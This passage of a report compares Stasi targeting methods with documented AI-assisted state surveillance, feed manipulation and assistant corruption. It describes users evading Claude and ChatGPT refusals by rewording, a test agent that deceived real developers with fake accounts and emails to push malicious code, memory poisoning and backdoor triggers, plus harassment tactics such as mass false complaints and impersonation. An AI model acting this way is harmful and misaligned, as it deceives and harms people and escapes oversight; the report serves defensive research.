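The Stasi's directive required officers to find "points of attachment", such as a conflict or a compromising fact, before planning any measures. Anthropic's report covers this step better than OpenAI's because several of the users Anthropic banned had used Claude for this analysis.

One of them worked in Chinese and was interested in Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. This user extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels using other software, then used Claude to turn them into structured records. These included profiles of people who might be vulnerable because of financial stress, separation from their families or disillusionment. The user singled out targets who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services can use those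 relatives as leverage.

The user's immediate purpose was to recruit informants with offers of payment, not to silence anyone. Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect and translated the replies, so a user who knew no Arabic could keep up conversations for days. But the same profile can serve either purpose, since someone in debt is easier both to recruit with money and to ruin. Anthropic reports that the user was also planning a campaign of mass complaints and bot activity against exiled Uyghur journalists, notably those at the *Uyghur Post*, but does not report that it was carried out.

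Another group of banned users compiled dossiers for what Anthropic believes is a Chinese intelligence operation on religious affairs. Their targets ranged from public figures to private citizens and included senior Catholic cardinals in Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong practitioners. Each dossier followed a template with places for the target's China-related activities, scandals and *zhuashou* ("grab handles"), a Communist Party term for exploitable leverage. According to Anthropic, many teams of analysts once did this work, and a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month.

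A Stasi officer looked for a person's weak points after someone had opened a case. If the template for every dossier includes a space for leverage, the search becomes routine, and an agency can end up with compromising material on people it does not yet plan to pressure.

### From the file to a decision

In another Chinese case, the model came close to choosing the targets. A police academy student used Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which here covers stopping people on their way to petition, summoning them for coercive "talks" and closely monitoring their movements and communications. These are all open forms of pressure. Anthropic does not report whether the police acted on the list.

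Two Iranian units that Anthropic links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies stored the information they collected in a shared case-management system called "Arman". A person's file held a national ID, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and a tab labelled "action". One unit, part of an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets. It picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts from those tweets. The other unit had Claude write tools for harvesting identities and mass-reporting Telegram accounts. Anthropic does not say what officials entered under "action". If investigators ever obtain these files, they should check that tab first, since written approvals and results supplied much of the proof against the Stasi.

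In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to do the work of an engineering team on Lakana 360, a platform built for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can also target individuals, because a user can enter any number and get a dossier on its holder. At the operator's request, the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes these dossiers. Claude wrote software and did not analyse anyone's calls. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the system in use.

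### Borrowing someone the targets trust

Anthropic linked the case most directly relevant to Zersetzung to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group rather than a security agency. The operators had Claude clone a real activist's personal Telegram account. The model read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran, and they used the impersonation accounts to send a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

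The operators wanted to persuade and recruit these people, so this was not repression. But their technique addresses a problem that took the Stasi a great deal of effort, finding and recruiting informers among a target's friends and colleagues. Someone who can convincingly imitate one of Selma's friends in writing has a substitute for an informer, at least until she phones the friend. Operators are documented to have impersonated a real person to his own contacts in this way. It is a modest inference that a security agency would use the technique to isolate someone.

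### Where the models refused and where they helped

Claude and ChatGPT tended to refuse requests that stated the harm openly and to help with those that looked like ordinary office work or programming. Claude refused to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas at scale, but it drafted recruitment messages for the same user. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. The police academy student was refused at first but got the ten names on a later attempt. In another Chinese case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

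This pattern has a cause besides careless training. Translating a message, building a web form and tidying up a monthly report involve the same work whether the client is a charity or a secret police force. A model that judges each request separately often has little evidence of which kind of client it is helping.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), an October study from outside the companies, found something similar. Hussain put 110 surveillance-related requests to the public version of ChatGPT and read every answer. Of the 55 requests in plain language, 33 received substantive guidance. Of the 55 worded to get around refusals, 40 succeeded. Across both sets, the model helped with 12 of 15 requests about surveillance infrastructure and 12 of 17 about profiling, locating or identifying individuals, but only 8 of 18 about disinformation and censorship.

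These numbers apply to Hussain's list of requests and do not measure how often ChatGPT complies in general. Hussain developed the list partly by trying prompts on ChatGPT, ran most of the prompts once between March and May 2026, and could not tell which version of the model was answering. Some requests, such as one for a facial recognition system with many cameras, could come from a legitimate engineer. The study also did not test whether the guidance would work or whether it went beyond what a search engine offers. It does show that a user could get such help without special access or skill.

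Refusals may also shift the work to other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that the company had seen actors switch to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

### The Stasi's procedure beside the current cases

The table follows the Stasi's steps in order. Its second and third columns combine what the companies observed with what operators wrote about themselves. No single agency is known to do everything those columns describe.

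| Stasi step | What AI does | What people still do | What remains undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a first lead | Scores posts for political sensitivity and flags possible targets | Decide which groups and topics count as threats | How often a flag leads to action against the person |
| Gathering information | Writes collection software; sorts and translates the material | Provide access to phone networks and state databases | How much agencies collect with models they run themselves |
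| Looking for points of attachment | Profiles money trouble, family separation, scandals and other leverage | Write the templates and choose whom to profile | How often the profiles are right |
| Setting a goal and planning | Drafts plans for recruitment and for campaigns against exile media | Set the goals; plan without the model when it refuses | A complete plan to disrupt one person's work and private life |
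| Approving the plan | Nothing known | Receive the reports and presumably decide | Who signs off, and whether anyone overrules a model's suggestion |
| Carrying out measures | Writes messages and fake evidence; converses under a false identity | Run fake accounts, pose as officials, put up posters | Secret changes to the target's own feed, assistant or services |
| Recording results | Edits status reports and formats files for handover | Supply the claims of success | Any independent measurement of the effect on targets |

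AI is most useful for reading and writing, which took up a lot of the Stasi's labour. The repressive measures themselves still depend mostly on people, except those that are pieces of text.

Researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital threats to civil society, read Anthropic's cases in much the same way. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), whose main points appear in anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), describes four shifts. AI replaces some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that cross-border repression used to require. It assembles scattered public information into reports on a person's contacts, politics, whereabouts and vulnerabilities. Agencies build it into fixed workflows that a few staff can oversee. They can then use the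 results to follow people in person, coerce them, recruit informants or hinder civil society groups.

The cases support the first three quite well. The fourth mostly describes what the output could be used for, and the researchers note that Anthropic's report does not show that the reconnaissance led to physical attacks. Axios reports Klein's narrower view that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That is probably right about groups but may be less true of individuals, because an office that can produce thousands of dossiers a month can look at people who would not have justified a week of an analyst's time.

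### A model that put pressure on strangers

In all these cases, a human decided to target someone. The fifth control position, a model with a hidden loyalty or aims of its own, requires no such decision. Until recently, the evidence for it came from laboratories, but in July 2026 a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reached people outside the laboratory.

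The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models with internet access. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.

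In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets. The agent set up fake accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub and presented the code as a bug fix. One account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. The agent also sent the developers deceptive emails to press them to accept it. A human maintainer noticed the malicious code and rejected it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

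Nobody had told the agent to deceive or pressure these developers. In a statement carried by the news site tbreak, the institute said it had not previously seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person outside a test environment. The false reviewer is especially close to older methods, because the Stasi also used seemingly unconnected people to back up each other's stories.

This was still not covert personalized repression by a machine. The agent was trying to get its code accepted, and the developers were the people who could accept it. It did not try to silence or punish them, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it used knowledge of their private lives. The episode was short, and the maintainer saw through it. The testers had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and Anthropic said the conditions did not represent any of its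 production models.

Models that pursue a goal someone else gave them are far more common than models with hidden aims, and may matter most for a threat assessment. Suppose an official asks an agent to reduce hostile coverage of a ministry without saying how. If the agent wears down one journalist to do it, the official can truthfully deny having ordered that. No one has documented such a case, but the institute's test makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

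### How far to trust the evidence

AI companies can only report on their own users. They cannot see an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, which is how the Chinese teams preferred to work, according to the drafts OpenAI saw. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. The published cases therefore show that certain practices exist, but not how common they are. They also provide little evidence about agencies in democracies, which might use AI under ordinary contracts and therefore not appear in lists of banned accounts.

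Anthropic's stated confidence about who was behind each operation varies a good deal. It has high confidence that the Iranian units belonged to state security entities. For a Chinese operation that monitored public opinion, it has medium confidence that a contractor was working for government clients. In the Uyghur case, it has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. An assessor who cites these cases should include the confidence levels, because "China profiled Uyghurs with Claude" is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes.

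The operators' own claims call for even more caution. The user whose drafts OpenAI read was writing about the success of operations, presumably for superiors, and had the same reasons to exaggerate as a Stasi officer. OpenAI could check some of the claims. It found one of the rare hashtags the drafts mentioned and recognised the name of a website it had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024. It did not check most of the claims about offline measures in this way.

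Other evidence offers some support. Both companies separately found Chinese users with apparent state links who were monitoring or harassing Li Ying. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad. CIVICUS Lens cites an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries. Half of them said that the authorities had interrogated or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad. This evidence makes the campaigns credible but doesn't show how much AI contributes to them. An article in The Strategist about a report produced with the Human Rights Foundation says that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship, but censorship is different from targeting one person.

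The companies also have their own interests, so their choice of cases is not neutral. OpenAI's June report promotes "democratic AI" and American technological leadership, a message that gives the company a reason to publicize cases involving Chinese operators. This does not make the cases false, and both companies also published failures of their own safeguards or limits to what they could verify.

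No public case shows a security agency secretly altering what a target's own feed or AI assistant displayed. In the cases above, the agencies themselves used the assistant to read about their victims or write to them. The attempts to get dissidents' accounts restricted also came from outside the platforms, through false complaints. However, threat reports would be unlikely to reveal secret changes to a target's feed or assistant, because they describe customers who broke a company's rules, whereas an order to make such changes would go to the company itself or to someone who works there.

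## Tracing hidden targeting through feeds and search

If an agency got a platform to act against one of its users, the platform would probably make a small adjustment to its ranking system, where engineers make small changes all the time. X offers the best view of such a system because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, beginning in 2023.

### How a feed puts posts in order

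*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced how the version of the software X released in 2025 builds a feed. When a user opens the app, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reposting it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight that reflects how much X values that reaction, then adds up the results to get the post's score for that user.

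By default, the 2025 code then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from a stranger and by 0.75 if it is a reply, so a stranger's reply keeps about 56 percent of its score. Further filters can remove posts labelled as spam, violence or adult content. The software sorts the remaining posts by score and mixes in advertisements.

X changed its prediction model in January 2026 but still adds up weighted predictions of how users will react to a post. According to X (2026), the newer code gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, so a post ranks lower if the model predicts these reactions.

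Someone with the right access could reduce one account's reach by attaching a label that triggers a filter or a multiplier, changing a setting, or training the model to expect little interest in that account. The 2025 code contains a label called "DoNotAmplify", but not the rules for applying it. It also lets X's language model, Grok, label posts as spam or low quality, but the published code receives only the resulting labels. Bekavac and Mayer point out that a label's name gives little information about its criteria. Their example is a "safety blocklist" in Muse, an AI agent from Meta, that included the websites of the BBC and the *New York Times*.

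Bekavac and Mayer also could not see the values X used in practice, which X sets outside the code and can vary between groups of users. X has since published more. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the August 2026 release included working weights and the code that decides whether to quietly remove a post from recommendations. Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the published code. General rules would also not reveal which accounts carry a label, so an auditor needs to know how small a group X can apply a setting to, and whether it can be one person.

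### A penalty on one account

Suppose Selma, the exiled journalist, posts a new investigation and the software scores it for one of her followers. With made-up numbers and only three reactions, the sum might look like this:

| Reaction | Predicted chance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Reply | 0.03 | 10 | 0.30 |
| "Not interested" | 0.002 | −50 | −0.10 |
| Score | | | 0.40 |

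Two posts have higher scores, so Selma's comes third in this follower's feed. Someone then puts a hidden multiplier of 0.5 on her account, which cuts her post's score from 0.40 to 0.20. If 37 other posts score between 0.20 and 0.40, hers drops to 40th place. X scores each post independently, so no other score changes. Each of the 37 posts moves up one place, and the feed still looks normal to the follower.

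If the same thing happens to 300 followers who open the app that day, and only one in ten scrolls down to 40th place, 30 people see the post. With a 20 percent chance that each of them likes it, Selma gets about six likes. She would have gotten about 60 if all 300 had seen the post in third place.

Selma receives no message about any of this. The post looks normal on her profile, and she can't check its position in her own feed because X removes a viewer's own posts before scoring. She notices only the lack of response, which could also mean that her investigation didn't interest people.

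A multiplier is easier to deny than a ban because followers who scroll far enough can still find the post. Its size would not look odd, since the 2025 code lowers the score of every stranger's reply by almost as much. The damage might also outlast the penalty. X's model predicts reactions from each user's past behaviour, so followers who have not reacted to Selma for months may look as if they have lost interest in her. This lasting effect is inferred from how the model works and has not been measured.

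### Changing what the target sees

An attacker could also alter the target's feed, for example by filling it with bleak or hostile posts. A Facebook experiment made public in 2014 was an early test of whether changing a feed affects people's mood. For one week, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Users who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words in their own, and those who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. With over half a million users, the researchers could detect very small differences, but they counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. PNAS, which published the study, later attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out.

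Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, asked people how they felt. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, involved 1,256 American X users who agreed to install a browser extension. After three days of normal use, the extension reordered their feeds for a week. Some participants saw far fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and others saw more.

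On a scale of 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second, and sadness changed in the same directions by about 4 points. The researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment. Although participants had installed the extension themselves, about 74 percent said they had not noticed it having any impact.

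Two other experiments lasted longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had used the chronological feed before the study, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following accounts they had discovered through it. Neither switch significantly changed well-being.

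*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feed rankings on desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. The 9,386 participants included a control group. Together, the rankings reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no effect on well-being, though participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

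These small averages don't rule out serious harm to one person. Suppose a change in the feed made one user in a hundred worse off by one standard deviation and didn't affect the other 99. The average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, which even an experiment as large as Stray and colleagues' would probably miss. None of the researchers tailored the feed to a participant's divorce or debts, the way a Stasi officer would have, and Stray and colleagues were trying to help participants.

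However, the averages are not evidence that such harm occurs. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the hostile posts from people's feeds, and the effect on mood was modest and apparently brief. A target can also close the app. Researchers have shifted people's mood for a short time in an experiment without most participants noticing, but the claim that an attacker could wear one person down over months through a feed alone is a fairly weak inference.

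Leaving posts out of a target's feed seems more useful to an attacker. If Selma never sees a colleague's call for contributors or a foundation's deadline, she loses an opportunity without feeling any worse. That is also an inference, but a feed can leave out a post much more easily than it can change someone's mental state.

Only the platform's owner, a state that can compel the owner, or an insider with the right access can reorder a target's feed from within. The owner may also hold data that is especially useful for targeting. The 2025 code could record how many posts labelled left, right or neutral it had shown to each viewer. This logging was off by default, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used the labels for ranking.

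An outsider can post hostile replies and send messages, but normally can't choose the order of the feed without software on the target's own device. Piccardi and colleagues rearranged X feeds without the platform's help, using a browser extension that changed the posts before they reached the screen. If Selma suspects that someone has altered her feed, an investigator should check her browser and compare the feed on another device before blaming the platform.

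### Danny Mekić and the posts nobody could find

Reducing a target's visibility to others has left much better evidence. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal scholar and privacy activist, used X to share an article he had written for the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. It criticised a proposed European law against child abuse, which he believed would enable mass surveillance. Shortly afterwards other users told him they couldn't find him, according to Universiteit Leiden (2025), where he was a doctoral candidate. He could still see their posts, so nothing in his own feed would have alerted him.

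X had not told Mekić about any restriction. Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that X's automated detection system had flagged his post as a possible breach of its policy against child abuse. On 13 and 15 October, Mekić asked X for his data. He received a reply a month later that he considered inadequate, and went to court three days after that. X explained the reason for the restriction only during the proceedings.

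Mekić won two cases in Amsterdam. On 5 July 2024 the district court awarded him damages for the undisclosed restriction. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes this as the first ruling he knows of on shadow banning under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give users reasons for such restrictions. In the other case, about Mekić's personal data, the court ordered X to explain how its system had made the decision and which factors it had used, or pay a penalty of €4,000. The dispute went to appeal in 2025.

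The known facts suggest that a crude filter hid Mekić from view because it failed to distinguish an article about child abuse law from a post promoting abuse. Nothing suggests that anyone at X chose him for his views, although he disappeared just after publishing criticism, as a targeted critic would. It took legal action to establish even this much, and a less determined user would have known only that the timing was suspicious.

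A Belgian case comes closer to political targeting. According to Brussels Signal (2024), Meta limited the reach of Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament for the far-right party Vlaams Belang, in 2021, accusing him of hate speech, harassment and support for dangerous people and organisations. The Ghent Court of Appeal found that Meta had not provided enough evidence for these accusations and had unlawfully profiled him by his political beliefs, and it awarded him €27,279. The ruling does not establish that Meta meant to end his political career or that a state asked it to act.

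These cases can't show how common undisclosed restriction is, because they include only people who found out about it and could go to court. Counting complaints wouldn't show this either, since some users wrongly blame a shadow ban when a post draws little interest, and others never notice a real one. Mekić told Universiteit Leiden (2025) that platforms prefer that users can't check for restrictions, because users who could check could also complain or sue. A help desk's denial is also weak evidence, since an employee who sees no suspension on an account may honestly say that nothing is wrong.

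In August, Bell reported in *X is testing a tool* (2026) that X was trying out a way for users to see whether it had restricted their posts. According to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026), the tool mainly provides aggregated statistics in raw data files. Such a tool could have helped Mekić, whose restriction came from X's ordinary moderation. It offers much less protection against X's owner, who decides what goes into the files. Aggregated figures could also hide a penalty that affected only some posts or some followers.

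### Hui Bo and an attack from outside

Outsiders without access to a platform's settings can still reduce a person's reach by using the platform's rules against them. The best-described example comes from the user linked to Chinese police whose status reports ChatGPT edited. One target in those reports was Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government with about 11,000 followers on X.

According to the user, operators first posted abusive replies to Hui's posts and provoked him into arguing back. They then filed thousands of complaints that his replies broke X's rules. They wanted X's automated systems to downgrade his account, and the user claimed that X did restrict it as a result. The operators also said they had created dozens of accounts that looked like Hui's, so that anyone who searched for him would find the fakes.

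When OpenAI checked X on 29 November 2025, visitors had to click through a warning page to see Hui's profile. The top search results for his name were accounts that used his name and picture, but none was his real, verified account. Some of the fakes listed an email address and phone number that did not appear on Hui's own profile, which may have been a further attempt to harass him. On Bluesky, OpenAI found five accounts that appeared to impersonate him, all created on 5 December 2024. The user had said that fake accounts there were meant to be in place before dissidents started using the platform.

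OpenAI could not confirm whether or how anyone had sent the abusive reports. The restriction and the lookalikes are documented, but the provocation and the thousands of complaints are the operators' claims, and the link between the complaints and the restriction is inferred. The user's account of events is credible because it matches what OpenAI saw on X, but the operators could have taken credit for a restriction with another cause, such as Hui breaking a rule in an angry reply or an automated filter reacting to something else.

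The provocation would have made the operation especially deniable. If Hui answered abuse with abuse, a moderator reading only his replies would see a real violation and might restrict him in good faith. To see that someone had set him up, moderators would have to review the whole exchange and check who complained and when. Forged evidence makes this even harder. The user suggested that operators in another campaign had attached AI-generated "screenshots" to some of their false reports.

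Hui and Mekić both became hard to find, but for reasons an investigator could tell apart. A restriction on X hid Mekić, while copycat accounts crowded Hui out of the search results. Such accounts leave traces that anyone can examine, such as creation dates and reused pictures. Five similar accounts created on the same day are better evidence of coordination than a restriction, which could have many causes.

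Operators can also try to influence the search results for a target's name. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that the order of search results can affect political beliefs. When OpenAI searched for the three dissidents whom operators had linked to one sex scandal, it found similar stories on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr and other sites. The stories always named the same three people together, in sensational and often pornographic language. Gossip doesn't normally spread in such a fixed form, so the repetition suggests a common source. To plant such pages, an attacker needs only accounts on the sites that host them. The search engine's owner could instead move an existing page up the results, which would leave no new pages for outsiders to find.

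### Ordinary causes of the same signs

Reach varies widely even without interference. OpenAI found six posts on X from a batch that a Russia-linked user had generated with one prompt. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, received 57. Anyone comparing Selma's figures with a colleague's has to allow for such differences first.

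Platforms also change their formulas often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted after Twitter's first code release in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A journalist whose posts start long discussions could lose reach after such a change even if nobody meant to target her.

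Smaller changes have followed. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the published code by a user called Mick, lists four increases since August in the penalty for posts that the model expects people to mark "not interested". It also describes automatic 30-day labels for gibberish and for replies posted too fast. Someone answering a flood of abuse may look like a spammer, though X has recently exempted more replies to people who wrote first. These details come from one user, so an investigator should check them against the code for the relevant dates.

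The table lists each sign with its innocent explanations and the positions of control from which someone could cause it deliberately. It includes a state only where that state can compel the platform's owner.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Who could cause it deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Views fall suddenly | A ranking update; an automatic spam label | Owner, state or insider; an outsider through false complaints |
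| Views fall slowly | Followers lose interest or leave the platform | Owner, state or insider, with a small lasting penalty |
| The account is missing from search | A safety filter misread a post | Owner, state or insider; an outsider through false complaints |
| Copies appear above the real account | Scammers imitate many well-known people | An outsider; an owner or insider who leaves the copies in place |
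| A warning page covers the account | The person broke a rule; a filter made a mistake | An outsider through provocation and complaints; owner, state or insider |
| An old accusation rises in web search | News has revived interest in it | An outsider who plants pages; the search engine's owner, a state or an insider |
| The person's own feed turns bleak, or friends vanish from it | The news is bad; the person lingered on such posts; friends post less | Owner, state or insider; someone who controls software on the device |

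The risk from insiders is more than theoretical. According to OpenAI, the US Department of Justice alleged in a 2023 case against Chinese police officers that they had recruited a security engineer from at least one Western communications company. The allegation is not evidence that the engineer altered anyone's feed.

A model with a hidden loyalty could also produce several of these signs, and would leave less for an investigator to find. X says its newer system has dropped every hand-written ranking feature and relies on a model to estimate relevance. If someone had trained that model to predict little interest in a certain author, the ranking weights and filters could all be normal, and no employee would need to touch the author's account. No public case of this exists. To rule it out, an auditor would have to test the model's predictions directly, because the surrounding code would not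 reveal the problem.

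## Tracing hidden targeting through assistants and online services

A feed arranges posts that other people have written, so an investigator can compare the posts it shows with those it leaves out. But an AI assistant writes each answer from scratch, which leaves no original to compare it with. People also rely on assistants to write code, plan trips and deal with companies, so a bad answer can do practical harm.

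### Five layers behind an answer

Someone who wanted an assistant to treat Selma, the exiled journalist, worse than other users could intervene at any of five layers.

| Layer | Who controls it | What trace it leaves | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The provider, and any business that deploys the assistant | Edit history and logs, if the company keeps them | Usually not, though some companies publish a general version |
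| Stored memory | The service and the user; anyone else who gets into the account | The saved entry itself | Often, in the settings, but perhaps not everything the service has stored |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever writes the pages or files; the provider, which decides how the assistant searches | The documents, and a log of what the assistant retrieved | Partly, if the answer lists its sources |
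| Routing to another model | The provider or the company hosting the model | A log of which model answered | Rarely more than the model's name |
| Training | The developer; anyone who can slip material into the training data | Training records and older versions of the model | No |

### One edit to Grok's instructions

System instructions are ordinary text that the software places before the conversation, so changing them takes minutes. Several incidents in 2025 showed this with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. On 14 May, someone changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, according to a company statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them, then added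 a monologue about white farmers.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that *Times* journalists later measured the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the various instructions xAI had used. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May instructions. Under the July instructions, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

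By 11 July, the edits to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although its answers still leaned left on topics such as abortion. A business version that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the instructions caused most of the shift.

Musk also intervened over individual answers. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then named low fertility rates instead.

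Such edits can also have unintended effects. In July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which xAI blamed on an update that accidentally brought back old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours.

People noticed these changes quickly because they affected everyone who used Grok on X. Adding a line for Selma's account alone would probably take little more work, but only she would receive the strange answers. The speed and power of such edits are documented, but their use against one chosen user is not.

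### Memory, sources, substitutes and training

Many assistants save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026), researchers planted a preference for insecure programming in this memory. They found 17 requests for which ChatGPT wrote safe code without the planted entry and vulnerable code with it, and 14 such requests for Google's Gemini. If someone planted an entry like this in Selma's account, every program she asked for might be a little less safe. She could find the entry by reading her saved memories, but few people think to check them when code fails.

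An outsider can influence an assistant's answers by planting documents for it to retrieve. An assistant that searches the web for a dissident's name might repeat planted scandal stories like those OpenAI found. If it lists its sources, Selma can check whether several of them appeared on the same day, but she can't see the better sources it left out.

A service can also switch models, for instance by sending easy questions to a cheaper one. Even two copies with the same name may behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions on topics that are sensitive in China. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 diverged clearly from a mostly Western comparison group, but the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The two copies were nearly indistinguishable on sensitive American topics. An investigator therefore needs to know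 which company ran the model as well as the model's name.

Providers can also interrupt an answer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a model trained and hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When the agent was asked about topics such as Hong Kong politics, its replies repeatedly broke off with the message "unknown error". The interruptions depended on the topic, not on who was asking, but they show how a provider could plausibly deny interfering, because most users would blame their connection.

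Training is the hardest layer to inspect. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three kinds of deliberate corruption: a general political bias, which ordinary testing usually reveals; a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears; and a hidden loyalty, which needs no trigger. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of quite different sizes.

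Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as a type of software and a company's name, so the developer's own tests are unlikely to activate them. A person's name could presumably be a trigger too. Auditors look for hidden loyalties by testing a model's behaviour and examining its internals, but a user who sees only her own conversations is very unlikely to find one.

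### Worse answers for some groups

Assistants can treat people differently without anyone intending it. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model tested did somewhat worse for users with less education or weaker English. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports milder differences. Models helped with career questions regardless of the user's age, gender or nationality, and only features such as tone and hedging varied. Political answers can also shift with a user's stated identity or opinion, and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) shows that some models are more sensitive to one than the other. If Selma and a colleague get different answers, an investigator should first check what each has told the assistant about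 herself.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a more worrying difference. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 and other models 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in the system instructions, saying, for example, that the code was for a financial institution or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, collecting 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model graded the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy in a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

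DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19 percent of the time without any added phrase, and 27.2 percent of the time when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred, which CrowdStrike calls an increase of almost 50 percent.

In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a web app for Uyghurs. The app looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it had no login check, so anyone could read the users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, while those in a website requested for a football fan club were much milder. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. A user who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere, but a missing login check could expose Selma's sources without her knowing.

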